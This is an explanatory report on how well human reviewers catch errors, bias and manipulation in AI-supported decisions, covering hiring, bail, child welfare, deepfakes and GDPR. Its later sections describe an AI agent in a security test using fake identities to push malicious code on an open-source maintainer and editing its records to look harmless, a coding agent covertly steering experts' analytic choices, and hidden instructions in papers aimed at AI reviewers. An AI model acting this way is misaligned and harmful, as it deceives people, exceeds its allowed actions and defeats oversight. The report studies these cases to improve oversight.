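In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission describe a large experiment in which reviewers didn't have to discover the bias for themselves. The experiment began with 528 people in Italy and Germany, who would serve as the applicants. They did sums for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back.

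The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well at the sums, as a stand-in for job performance, and who would pay back the most. The "generic" models used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. These models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third worked alone, a third saw grades from a fair AI and a third saw grades from a generic one. The researchers told the group with the fair AI that relying on it would ensure they didn't discriminate, and told the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

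Participants were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and they didn't follow either closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

Without AI, the professionals tended to choose women over otherwise similar men, although 51% had said they preferred male applicants. This tendency disappeared with the fair AI, while professionals who used the generic AI discriminated against women. The professionals also tended to favour Germans, and the fair AI did not reduce this bias. Those with the generic AI discriminated against Italians.

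The reviewers must have weakened the generic AI's bias by ignoring much of its advice. But they ignored the fair AI just as much, so they weren't identifying biased advice and rejecting it. Overruling a biased machine at random also reduces the bias in its decisions, by making them more arbitrary.

Professionals who had said they preferred a particular gender or nationality were also more likely to choose someone of that gender or nationality. Their preferences affected their choices about equally with a fair AI, a generic AI or none. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore found no sign of a problem they had worried about, that even a fair AI might help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely by giving them a neutral grade to adjust up or down.

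The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants to find out why people overrode the AI. These participants believed they were better than the AI at judging an applicant's particular situation and personal qualities, and they doubted that an AI could rate an interview. They also wanted more guidance on when to override, and feedback on whether they or the AI had been right.

In a real job, some of these would be good reasons to override. But in the experiment, the professionals saw only six facts about each applicant, and the generic AI used all six. Compared with the fair AI, the professionals' only extra information was the applicant's gender and nationality.

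The participants also said they put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair. The experiment gave them a similar incentive, because it paid them according to how well a chosen applicant had performed and paid nothing for fairness. The generic models were also more accurate, at about 92% against 85% for the fair ones, although the researchers didn't test either on a separate set of applicants. The results are therefore good evidence of how reviewers behave when an employer warns them about bias but rewards only performance. They don't show what would happen if the employer rewarded fairness too.

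### Defendants with risk scores

Green and Chen's 2019 experiments were an early sign that people may use a risk score differently for different groups. According to *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020), they recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Participants who saw a risk score were more likely to predict a higher risk for Black defendants. Dressel and Farid had also used Mechanical Turk to compare people's predictions with an algorithm's, but found no effect of race.

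Both findings could be right. People might judge a written description fairly evenly but accept a high score more readily when the defendant is Black. In that case, testing the people alone or the score alone would miss the problem.

Evidence from real courts mostly points the same way. Riley cites research suggesting that judges more often override in favour of white defendants and against Black and Latino ones, and Albright found that bail decisions in Kentucky became more racially unequal after judges began to see a score. But this doesn't happen to everyone who uses such tools. The most skilled bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had smaller racial gaps than their colleagues, and in the Commission's experiment AI did not make people act more on their own preferences.

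### Child welfare workers who narrowed a gap

The best evidence for human review comes from the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where staff had also spotted many of the faulty scores. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more out of 20. Under that policy, between August 2016 and May 2018, the county would have investigated 71% of the Black children and 51% of the white children whose cases were open to discretion, a gap of 20 percentage points. The staff, who could see the scores, investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points.

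The staff chose not to investigate 22% of the Black children and 18% of the white children whom the policy would have included. They also investigated 13% of the Black children and 19% of the white children whom it would have left out.

The researchers watched nine caseworkers and four supervisors at work and interviewed them. Five caseworkers said they took account of racial bias in who gets reported to the hotline. Others said they paid no attention to race. But many of them made a correction that would narrow the racial gap, whether or not they intended it to.

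Child welfare workers thought that the tool gave too much weight to a family's past contact with public services and too little to the allegation itself. A family that uses public mental health care leaves a record with the county, while a richer family that pays for a private therapist doesn't. In GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), an article about the research, a worker dismisses a ten-year-old prison sentence as irrelevant to what is happening today. Because Black families have more contact with public services on average, discounting old records tends to lower the number of Black children investigated. One supervisor said the narrower racial gap was "not the intention, just the outcome".

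This result is encouraging because the staff only needed to know what the tool measured badly, which they could learn from individual cases. They didn't need to detect a racial pattern.

### How to measure the gap

Soon after Cheng and colleagues finished their paper, the county told them that it used different data for its own analysis, and sent them a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

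| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (imaginary) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main result held in the second analysis, but another was reversed. The tool alone had been more accurate than the staff in the first analysis (51.0% to 46.5%) but was less accurate in the second (48.4% to 50.4%). The researchers no longer think their data show which is better.

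According to the new figures, staff investigated almost the same share of each group as they had before the tool existed, so they may have narrowed the tool's gap mostly by carrying on as before.

Another weakness of the comparison is that, in the new data, the policy would lead to investigations of 59% of these children, while the staff investigated 47%. Cheng and colleagues had chosen the cut-off of 15 partly because it would lead to about as many investigations as the staff carried out. A higher cut-off would make the comparison fairer, but it probably wouldn't remove the difference. Even if the county investigated only the children in the tool's highest category, the difference would be 11.7 points.

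Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the exercise is "purely theoretical", because the county never intended the tool to decide alone. They compare the staff's decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, using nearly 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points.

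The racial gap in investigations narrowed most, by 6 points, among reports with the highest scores. The tool flagged most of these for mandatory investigation. It seems to have corrected some of the staff's bias in these cases, and restricting their power to override it seems to have helped. The county apparently narrowed the gap largely by investigating more of the white children with high scores.

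One reason for caution is that Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan co-wrote the 2017 report on the tool's development, so they have a stake in its reputation. The overall gap also grew again in later years, although the reduction among the highest scores lasted. Stapleton and colleagues found a much smaller change, perhaps because they counted children instead of reports and had data only from 2015 to 2018.

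Cheng and colleagues' comparison is relevant to a county considering removing the staff, while Rittenhouse and colleagues' is relevant to one considering removing the tool. Both teams could be right, because they are answering different questions. If so, the staff and the tool together had a smaller racial gap than either would have had alone.

A smaller gap isn't always fairer, since children in one group may be in more danger, for example because more of them are poor. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore also estimated the gap between Black and white children who were equally likely to enter foster care within six months if left at home. That gap fell from about 9 to 10 points before the tool to 6 to 7 afterwards. This is a better measure, but people also decide which children enter foster care, and they may be biased too.

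*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment elsewhere in which giving child protection workers access to a risk score reduced unwarranted racial gaps in investigations of low-risk children. A low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. But only 4% of the children in contact with the agency were Black, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, so the result is based on relatively few families.

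Allegheny's staff may also have done better than many judges because they didn't decide alone. A caseworker and a supervisor both looked at each report, and staff often discussed difficult ones across their desks. Cheng and colleagues suspect this evened out individual prejudices, though they couldn't test it.

### Why bias is easier to count than to see

Suppose the bank's system approves 60% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B, although the groups are equally likely to repay. For every 100 applicants from group B, it refuses 50, but it would refuse 40 at group A's rate. The extra ten are refused because of the bias, but nothing in their files distinguishes them from the other 40. An officer who reads the files one by one may find a plausible reason for every refusal.

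He can't rely on his memory of past files either. If he sees 20 applicants from each group, the system has about a 30% chance of approving at least as many from group B as from group A. With 400 from each group, the bank would have about an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a standard statistical test.

The bank should compare the groups' approval rates before and after review. In the first example, the rates were equal before review and nine points apart afterwards, so the officer must have caused the gap. If the bank had compared only the final rates, it might have blamed the system and paid to replace it.

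It could also do this for each officer. Rittenhouse and colleagues calculated the racial gap for 29 of the hotline's staff and found that several had large gaps before the tool was introduced. The gaps varied less between staff afterwards. However, the study included anyone who had handled at least 20 calls in each period, and a large gap can easily arise by chance with so few calls.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of its experiment, recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This would give them information they can't get from individual files, but the experiment didn't test whether this information would change their decisions.

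The bank can't tell from counts which of the officer's 190 overrides to reverse. Someone has to reread the files, preferably without knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Because of the selective labels problem, the bank may also be unable to establish that the two groups were equally creditworthy.

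## Manipulation and deliberate attack: can a person catch what fools the machine?

The errors in the bank's scoring system discussed so far were accidental. A fraudster tries to cause one deliberately, and must then get it past the loan officer too.

Manipulation takes three main forms. An applicant can *game* the scoring rule by changing what the rule measures without becoming more likely to repay. An outsider can feed the system an adversarial input, such as a forged payslip. Or the system can *steer* the officer by presenting a case in a way that leads him to an answer he wouldn't have reached by himself. Steering can be deliberate or unintended.

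Whether the officer can resist manipulation depends mostly on whether he has evidence that the manipulator couldn't alter. He may learn nothing from studying a good forged payslip, but a five-minute call to the employer could settle the matter, provided he looks up the number himself instead of taking it from the payslip.

### Gaming a known rule

Suppose a lender's scoring system awards points for a low card balance on the day of the application. A man borrows €3,000 from his brother, clears his card, gets the loan, and runs the card up again the next week to pay his brother back. Every figure in his file is true, but a loan officer could still catch him by noticing the large payment from a relative on his bank statement, since the officer can consider where the money came from and the scoring rule ignores it. However, many honest applicants also get help from relatives, so it is usually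 hard to tell gaming from good behaviour in a single file.

Manipulation can be easier to see across thousands of files than in a single one. Colombia used a poverty score to decide which households could get benefits such as subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that after local officials learned the scoring formula, a suspiciously large number of households began to score just below the cut-off. An inspector reading one of those files would have had little reason to doubt it, but a chart of all the scores made the problem obvious. The paper also found signs that local politicians were involved. If people inside the process were a source of the manipulation, more human discretion might not have reduced it.

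Human judgement makes gaming harder in one respect, because nobody can tailor an application to a criterion that isn't written down. But it also makes the bank's decisions less consistent, and the protection weakens if loan brokers learn which stories a particular officer likes.

### Inputs that fool the machine but not the person

Changes to a picture that are too small for most people to notice can make an image classifier label a vase as a cat with high confidence, while a person still sees a vase.

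People aren't completely immune to these changes. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed participants two altered copies of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Participants chose the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance would predict, even when neither looked anything like a cat. But the changes only slightly biased people's forced guesses, whereas they make the classifier misidentify the picture. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) got people to make more outright mistakes, but only by showing them each image for about a fifteenth of a second, far less time than a loan officer spends on a decision.

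Attackers can also hide text that only software will read. In *"Positive review only"*, Nikkei Asia (2025) reported finding 17 research papers, from 14 institutions in eight countries, that contained hidden instructions telling AI tools to review them favourably. A scientist who reads such a paper herself won't notice the attack, but it won't affect her opinion either. She loses this protection if she works from an AI's summary, which the hidden instructions may have shaped.

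Likewise, the loan officer is a safeguard against this kind of input if he opens the original documents, but almost useless if he reads only what the system extracted from them.

### Forgeries that fool both

A *deepfake* is a picture, video or voice recording made or altered with AI that passes for real. Unlike the vase, it is usually meant to deceive people, and it may have to deceive software to do so.

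Most people are poor at spotting deepfakes. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with about 86,000 participants and put average accuracy at 55.5%, with a confidence interval that included 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Many of those fakes came from software that is now obsolete. A newer study, *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025), collected about 287,000 judgements from 12,500 players of an online quiz, who were right 62% of the time. A detector under development at Microsoft, where the researchers worked, was right more than 95% of the time. Companies tend to test their own detectors under favourable conditions, but the gap is large.

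An accuracy of 62% is even less useful in practice than it sounds, because most documents are genuine. Suppose 10 of 1,000 payslips are forged, and the officer correctly judges 62% of the forged ones and 62% of the genuine ones. He will catch about six forgeries and wrongly suspect 376 honest applicants, so fewer than one in 60 of his suspicions will be right. He could investigate all 382, but he will more likely learn to ignore his suspicions.

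Detectors are also less accurate on fakes unlike the ones they were trained on. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) gathered deepfakes that people had shared online during 2024. Open-source detectors did far worse on these than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but were still less accurate than human forensic analysts. These analysts are trained specialists who examine a file at length, and a bank can't have one look at every payslip.

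Ordinary people and machines also make different mistakes, so they can do better together. In *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2022) tested more than 15,000 people and a leading detector on real and fake videos. The two were about equally accurate. People who saw the detector's verdict did better than either alone, though a wrong verdict often made them less accurate. People clearly beat the detector on fakes of well-known political leaders. They may have used what they already knew about the leader to judge whether he would say such a thing, and a forger has much less control over that knowledge than over the video.

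A radiologist looking at a stranger's scan has no such knowledge. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) added lung cancers to some CT scans, removed them from others, and asked three radiologists for diagnoses without telling them about the changes. The researchers then told them and gave them a new set of scans.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists diagnosed an added cancer as real | 99% | 60% |
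| Radiologists called a patient healthy after the removal of a cancer | 94% | 87% |

The added cancers also fooled an automated screening program every time, so the same kind of forgery deceived both people and the machine. The warning helped a good deal with added cancers but very little with removed ones, presumably because a removal leaves nothing suspicious to look at. The study used three radiologists and software from 2019, so the exact percentages don't mean much today, but there is no reason to think that forgeries have become easier to see.

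These radiologists had only the scan, and the forger controlled all of it. In a hospital, they could compare it with an older scan stored elsewhere, repeat it on another machine or order a biopsy. A digital signature added by the scanner would reveal later changes to the file without anyone looking at the image. Against this kind of attack, permission to order a second scan would probably help radiologists more than getting better at spotting altered images.

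### An attacker can practise

If the scoring system lets through 1 in 100 forged payslips and the officer misses 1 in 5 of those, a random forgery has a 1 in 500 chance of getting past both.

But if the fraudster can get the same software, he can test forgeries in private until it accepts one. When he applies, the bank is relying on two checks but only the officer can still stop him, so his chance of success is now 1 in 5. If forgeries that fool the software also tend to fool people, his chance is higher still.

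The best argument for keeping a person in the process is that a fraudster can't rehearse on the particular officer who will check his documents. A failed attempt leaves his forgery, and perhaps his address, in the bank's files. But a second detector that the bank keeps secret and changes often would also be hard to practise on, so it would have some of the same advantage.

### When the machine makes the case

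People who hand work to an AI agent usually assume that they still make the decisions that matter, as Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) observes. The study it summarises, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), tested this assumption. It asked 50 people with experience in causal inference, the statistics of working out what causes what, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for farms. The cooperative's board would expand the service only if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

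Each participant worked with the coding agent Claude Code and had to make five decisions. Turner (2026) lists the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

| Decision | One option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
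| Which farms to assess | The full membership | Only enrolled farms |
| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | Discontinue | Roll out |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row, but the choice can change the answer. Suppose one large farm grows half of the crop and ten small farms grow the rest, and advice raises output by 6% on the small farms but has no effect on the large one. The average gain is 3% if farms are weighted by production. If each farm counts equally, it is about 5.5%, which is well above the board's threshold.

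For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without inventing evidence, and to switch to the other option if the data clearly supported it. Participants didn't know any of this.

On the four analytical decisions, they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if the agent had had no influence. The agent's support made people 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option. If nobody chose an option just to spite the agent, the coin settled roughly 72% of these decisions. In the other 28%, people would have made the same choice whatever the agent favoured, and they agreed with it half of the time by luck.

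KIberblick's German article on the study, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), reports that in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But even participants who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. Recording a view first, a common remedy for automation bias, may therefore give only modest protection here.

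More research experience, education or self-rated expertise didn't reliably protect people either, and nor did distrust of AI, as IT之家 reports.

### Influence that leaves no trace

Afterwards, the participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had given them, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. None guessed that its preferences had been set in advance, and those who had followed it every time were as confident as everyone else.

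Some of this may be normal professional practice. An analyst who finds an argument convincing will give the argument without naming the colleague who suggested it. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or just went along. Either way, a manager who read the justifications would have learned almost nothing about how much the agent had influenced the people who wrote them.

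People misjudge such influences without AI too. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed both groups' valuations about equally. The students admitted this, but most of the estate agents denied it and insisted that they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their own judgement.

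The agent's influence on the final recommendation was weaker. Its support for rolling out or discontinuing the service moved recommendations by 17 percentage points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.069). By that stage people could compare their own estimate with the board's bar, which gave them a firmer basis for deciding than the agent's opinion.

But that estimate came from the earlier decisions. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, the agent's assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. So someone who wanted a particular result could influence the choice of measure and the weighting of farms, then let the analyst draw the conclusion freely.

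Reviewers usually look for mistakes, and this kind of steering does not require any. Both options were defensible, so a reviewer could check every line of the analysis and find nothing wrong. Catch rates and false override rates cannot be calculated here because there are no wrong answers. The harm comes from a consistent tilt in one direction, and it would be serious if someone with a stake in the result chose that direction. A firm that sold advice to farms and could write the agent's hidden instructions could steer the farms' decisions without making the agent lie.

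The data was evidence that the agent couldn't control, and any participant could have run the analysis both ways to see whether the answer changed. Turner similarly recommends that people be able to explain, before putting their name to an analysis, why its choices fit the question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. With an agent to write the code, running the analysis both ways takes minutes. The hard part is noticing that there is a choice to make, since a fluent case for one option makes the other easy to overlook.

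### How far the result goes

The agent also made the analyses better and faster. According to IT之家, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. A cooperative that banned the agent to keep its analysts independent might therefore get many mistakes, even if the analysts made them independently. Following the agent was mostly sensible on questions with a right answer, which may be why people kept following it on questions without one.

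There are good reasons not to treat 86% as a general figure. The researchers had told the agent to take sides. Participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had no more than two years' experience in analysis. They had about an hour for a single task, which used artificial data and affected no real farms. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Participants also worked alongside the agent, whereas a loan officer with a veto usually sees a finished decision. The officer might be more critical of it, or might have even less chance to see what the agent had left out.

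Agents have preferences even without secret instructions. When the researchers ran the agent by itself with no assigned preferences, it chose the same combination of options in 91% of 123 runs.

The management scholar Nicolai Foss took up this last result in an essay of 7 November 2026, which Heil (2026) describes in *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*. If three departments recommend the same investment after using the same AI, their agreement may reflect the AI's assumptions rather than three separate assessments. Foss therefore wants organisations to distinguish several approvals from several independent evaluations. As an illustration, if three analysts chose at random between two options on five decisions, all five of their choices would match about once in 1,000 times. If each analyst accepted whatever an agent like this one chose, all five would match at least 75% of the time. Real analysts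 share training and habits, so they would agree more often than chance even without AI, but presumably not that often.

Foss reads the experiment as a case of real authority moving to the agent while formal authority stays with the person. He writes that an agent "can exercise substantial influence over a decision without formally making that decision". He thinks oversight needs expertise, independent judgement and effective authority, which includes enough time and freedom from pressure to approve. The experiment is mostly relevant to independent judgement. A reviewer who adopts the agent's assumptions before looking at the evidence may review the work conscientiously and still provide little scrutiny.

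He warns that the study doesn't show experts deferring at this rate in general. He also accepts that deference can be good, since an AI may suggest better assumptions than the person would have used. That seems right, and it means an organisation can't fix steering by telling people to defer less, because it still wants them to accept corrections to their code.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has asked for something close to Foss's second condition. In a September 2026 report, discussed in *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the committee argued that someone reviewing an automated outcome should be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. The analysts in the experiment had expertise and were completely free to disagree, but most of their decisions would still fall short of this standard. The experiment also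 shows that an organisation couldn't check whether it met the standard by asking its reviewers.

### A maintainer who refused

People do sometimes resist an agent that is trying to deceive them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Its *Incident Report* describes a test that went wrong in July 2026, which involved 122 runs of a security challenge using seven models. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that developers use to prevent misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

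In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, where anyone can propose changes. It created fake identities to press a maintainer, one of the people who approve changes, to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

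The agent controlled the explanation of the change, the people who seemed to support it and much of the record of what it had done, but not what the code would do when someone ran it. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in a secure, isolated environment to examine the change itself instead of relying on what was said about it. Neely (2026) concludes in *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* that approvers need independent context, not just the agent's account of what it proposes to do.

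The maintainer refused, but only 13.6% of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts refused a dangerous command. One likely reason is that the testers were answering their own assistant after a run of harmless requests, while the maintainer was dealing with strangers who wanted something. He also had a project to protect. AISI credits human judgement and caution around AI-generated code, along with standard security practice.

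However, software alerted AISI to the unsanctioned behaviour. It began on 25 July, and nobody at the institute noticed until 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Once people started looking, they stopped all the runs within about an hour. The monitoring worked, much as reading the code would, because it tracked what the agent was doing and didn't depend on what the agent said.

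AISI warns that the way it set up the test partly enabled the behaviour, and that it can't yet tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. It also says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

One refusal doesn't show how often maintainers catch such changes, and even a high catch rate would offer limited protection against an attacker that can keep trying. Suppose maintainers refuse 90% of such changes. If an agent approaches 20 projects and each maintainer decides independently, the chance that all 20 refuse is about 12%.

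## Blame, liability and the legal duty to review

A bank may have reasons to keep a loan officer even if he doesn't make its lending more accurate. If it wrongly refuses the woman who was in hospital, she will want somebody to answer for it, and the loan officer, unlike a scoring system, can apologise or be dismissed. She may also want a hearing, and reasons that she can dispute. People often value the chance to put their side even when it doesn't change the result, because it shows that they are considered worth listening to.

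When the state makes the decision, human review can also support democratic control. Voters can remove an elected judge, and members of parliament can question a minister about what officials did, but the company that wrote the risk score is unelected.

All these benefits depend on what the reviewer can do. An officer with ten seconds for each file can't give anyone a hearing. If he doesn't know why the score was low, any reason he offers is a guess. If his manager forbids overrides, the woman gains nothing by persuading him. A minister whose staff only pass on the software's decisions also has little control.

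### Operators who take the blame

People can blame a reviewer who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought the system had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on another reading that was misleading. A clogged pipe that helped start the accident had caused trouble for weeks, and managers had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times*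 ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response. Airbus had begun replacing the sensors on this model but had not yet replaced those on this plane. Much of the American news coverage focused on the pilots.

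Operators may deserve some of the blame. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone, according to the EDPS. But Uber's software had also failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while that software was driving. The local police chief said early on that Uber was probably not at fault. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company.

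Elish chose famous accidents and studied how the American press and public assigned blame, so the cases don't show how common the pattern is or how courts divide liability. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Newspapers blamed the computer. By the time the public heard about the overdoses, investigators had spent months on the causes and had found the manufacturer at fault. Operators seem most likely to take the blame while the facts are still unclear.

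A bank can therefore benefit from employing a reviewer who catches no errors, because he can be blamed if a decision goes wrong, but such a reviewer does not help the applicants.

### How blame changes decisions

People who expect blame try to avoid it, and the safest decision for them is often one that nobody can prove wrong. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes Keith White, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White couldn't pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. If the judge had released him and he had committed a crime, people would have known to blame the judge, but because he stayed in jail, nobody can tell whether he would have committed one.

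Albright studied what happened when Kentucky's legislature made leniency easier to defend. From March 2011, court officers scored defendants from 0 to 24 on a new checklist and could tell the judge over the phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law kept the checklist but recommended that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. A judge could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

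In Albright's model, judges care about blame as well as predicting risk, so the recommendation could change their decisions even though they could already hear the risk level. Suppose that jailing someone causes a judge 1 unit of discomfort, and that half of the people who get money bail can't pay it. Demanding money then causes 0.5 units on average. If releasing someone who goes on to offend causes 4 units, the judge will demand money whenever the chance of an offence is above 12.5%. Now suppose the recommendation lets the judge share the blame with the legislature, reducing the 4 units to 2. The cut-off rises to 25%, and people whose risk is between 12.5% and 25% now avoid money bail, although the judge has learned nothing new about them.

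Across about 131,000 cases, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%. For defendants just below the high-risk line, the rise was about 6 points, which is roughly 40% of the 16% rate among defendants just above the line.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before. To estimate how many, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation didn't. Crossing that line changed the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already used the label in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation by itself raised lenient bail by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 points, from 66%, for people who faced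 only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors, even though judges could see without a checklist that they were low risk.

This is strong evidence that the judges weren't just learning about risk. It is weaker evidence that they were avoiding blame, since some may have complied because the legislature had told them what it wanted, or because complying was easier than giving a reason.

The legislature had set an ambitious cut-off. About 90% of defendants scored below it, but judges had been lenient in only 32% of cases. A cut-off that matched their existing practice would have been 4 points instead of 14. Elected politicians thus exercised democratic control through the machine's recommendation, and the judges' power to override it limited that control.

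White defendants benefited more than Black defendants with the same scores. In a March 2024 draft of the paper, Albright estimated that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, judges had treated the two groups similarly at low and moderate risk. Under the law, Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average.

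Most of the racial difference in the recommendation's effect came from which judge heard the case. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often. When Albright allowed for each judge's response, the racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may have expected the recommendation to protect them less politically. But this pattern among judges may partly reflect differences between rural and urban counties, since it also loses significance once the analysis accounts for them. Albright left the racial results out of the main text of the 2025 version, so they are less settled than the main finding.

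### Judges before an election

A judge has the most to lose from a visible mistake just before an election. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) compares judges who were up for re-election with judges who weren't, using data on 38,953 bail hearings and 55 judges, 17 of whom faced re-election in 2017. Overall, judges released about two-thirds of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining. Just before the election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow its advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and defendants' pretrial misconduct changed little.

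NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* reports that most bail judges do worse than an algorithm that releases the same number of people, so they have room to improve. But judges who jail more people before an election may only be getting stricter, without getting better at telling who is dangerous, which could explain why the election study found no benefit. With only 17 judges standing for election, that study could also have missed a small benefit.

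In both studies, judges moved towards the recommendation when it offered them protection, whether it was to release people or to detain them. Departing from a recommendation can also attract blame. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal over the low bail set for a man who went on to kill. Critics pointed out that the bail had not matched the man's risk assessment. Albright also quotes a school therapist on ignoring a high-risk warning: "you're just going to let them go?"

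A bank can create the same pressure by accident. If it reprimands its officer when someone he approved against the score defaults, but never learns which of the people he refused would have repaid, he will learn to sign refusals. Even if he knows about the hospital stay, he may not act on it, because he would carry all the risk of being wrong.

### How a signature can weaken someone's rights

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a refusal of credit can. A firm may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention,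 express their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" in Article 22 gives firms a reason to add a token reviewer. If an officer glances at each refusal and clicks "approve", the bank can argue that the article doesn't apply and that the applicant therefore has no right under it to a proper human review.

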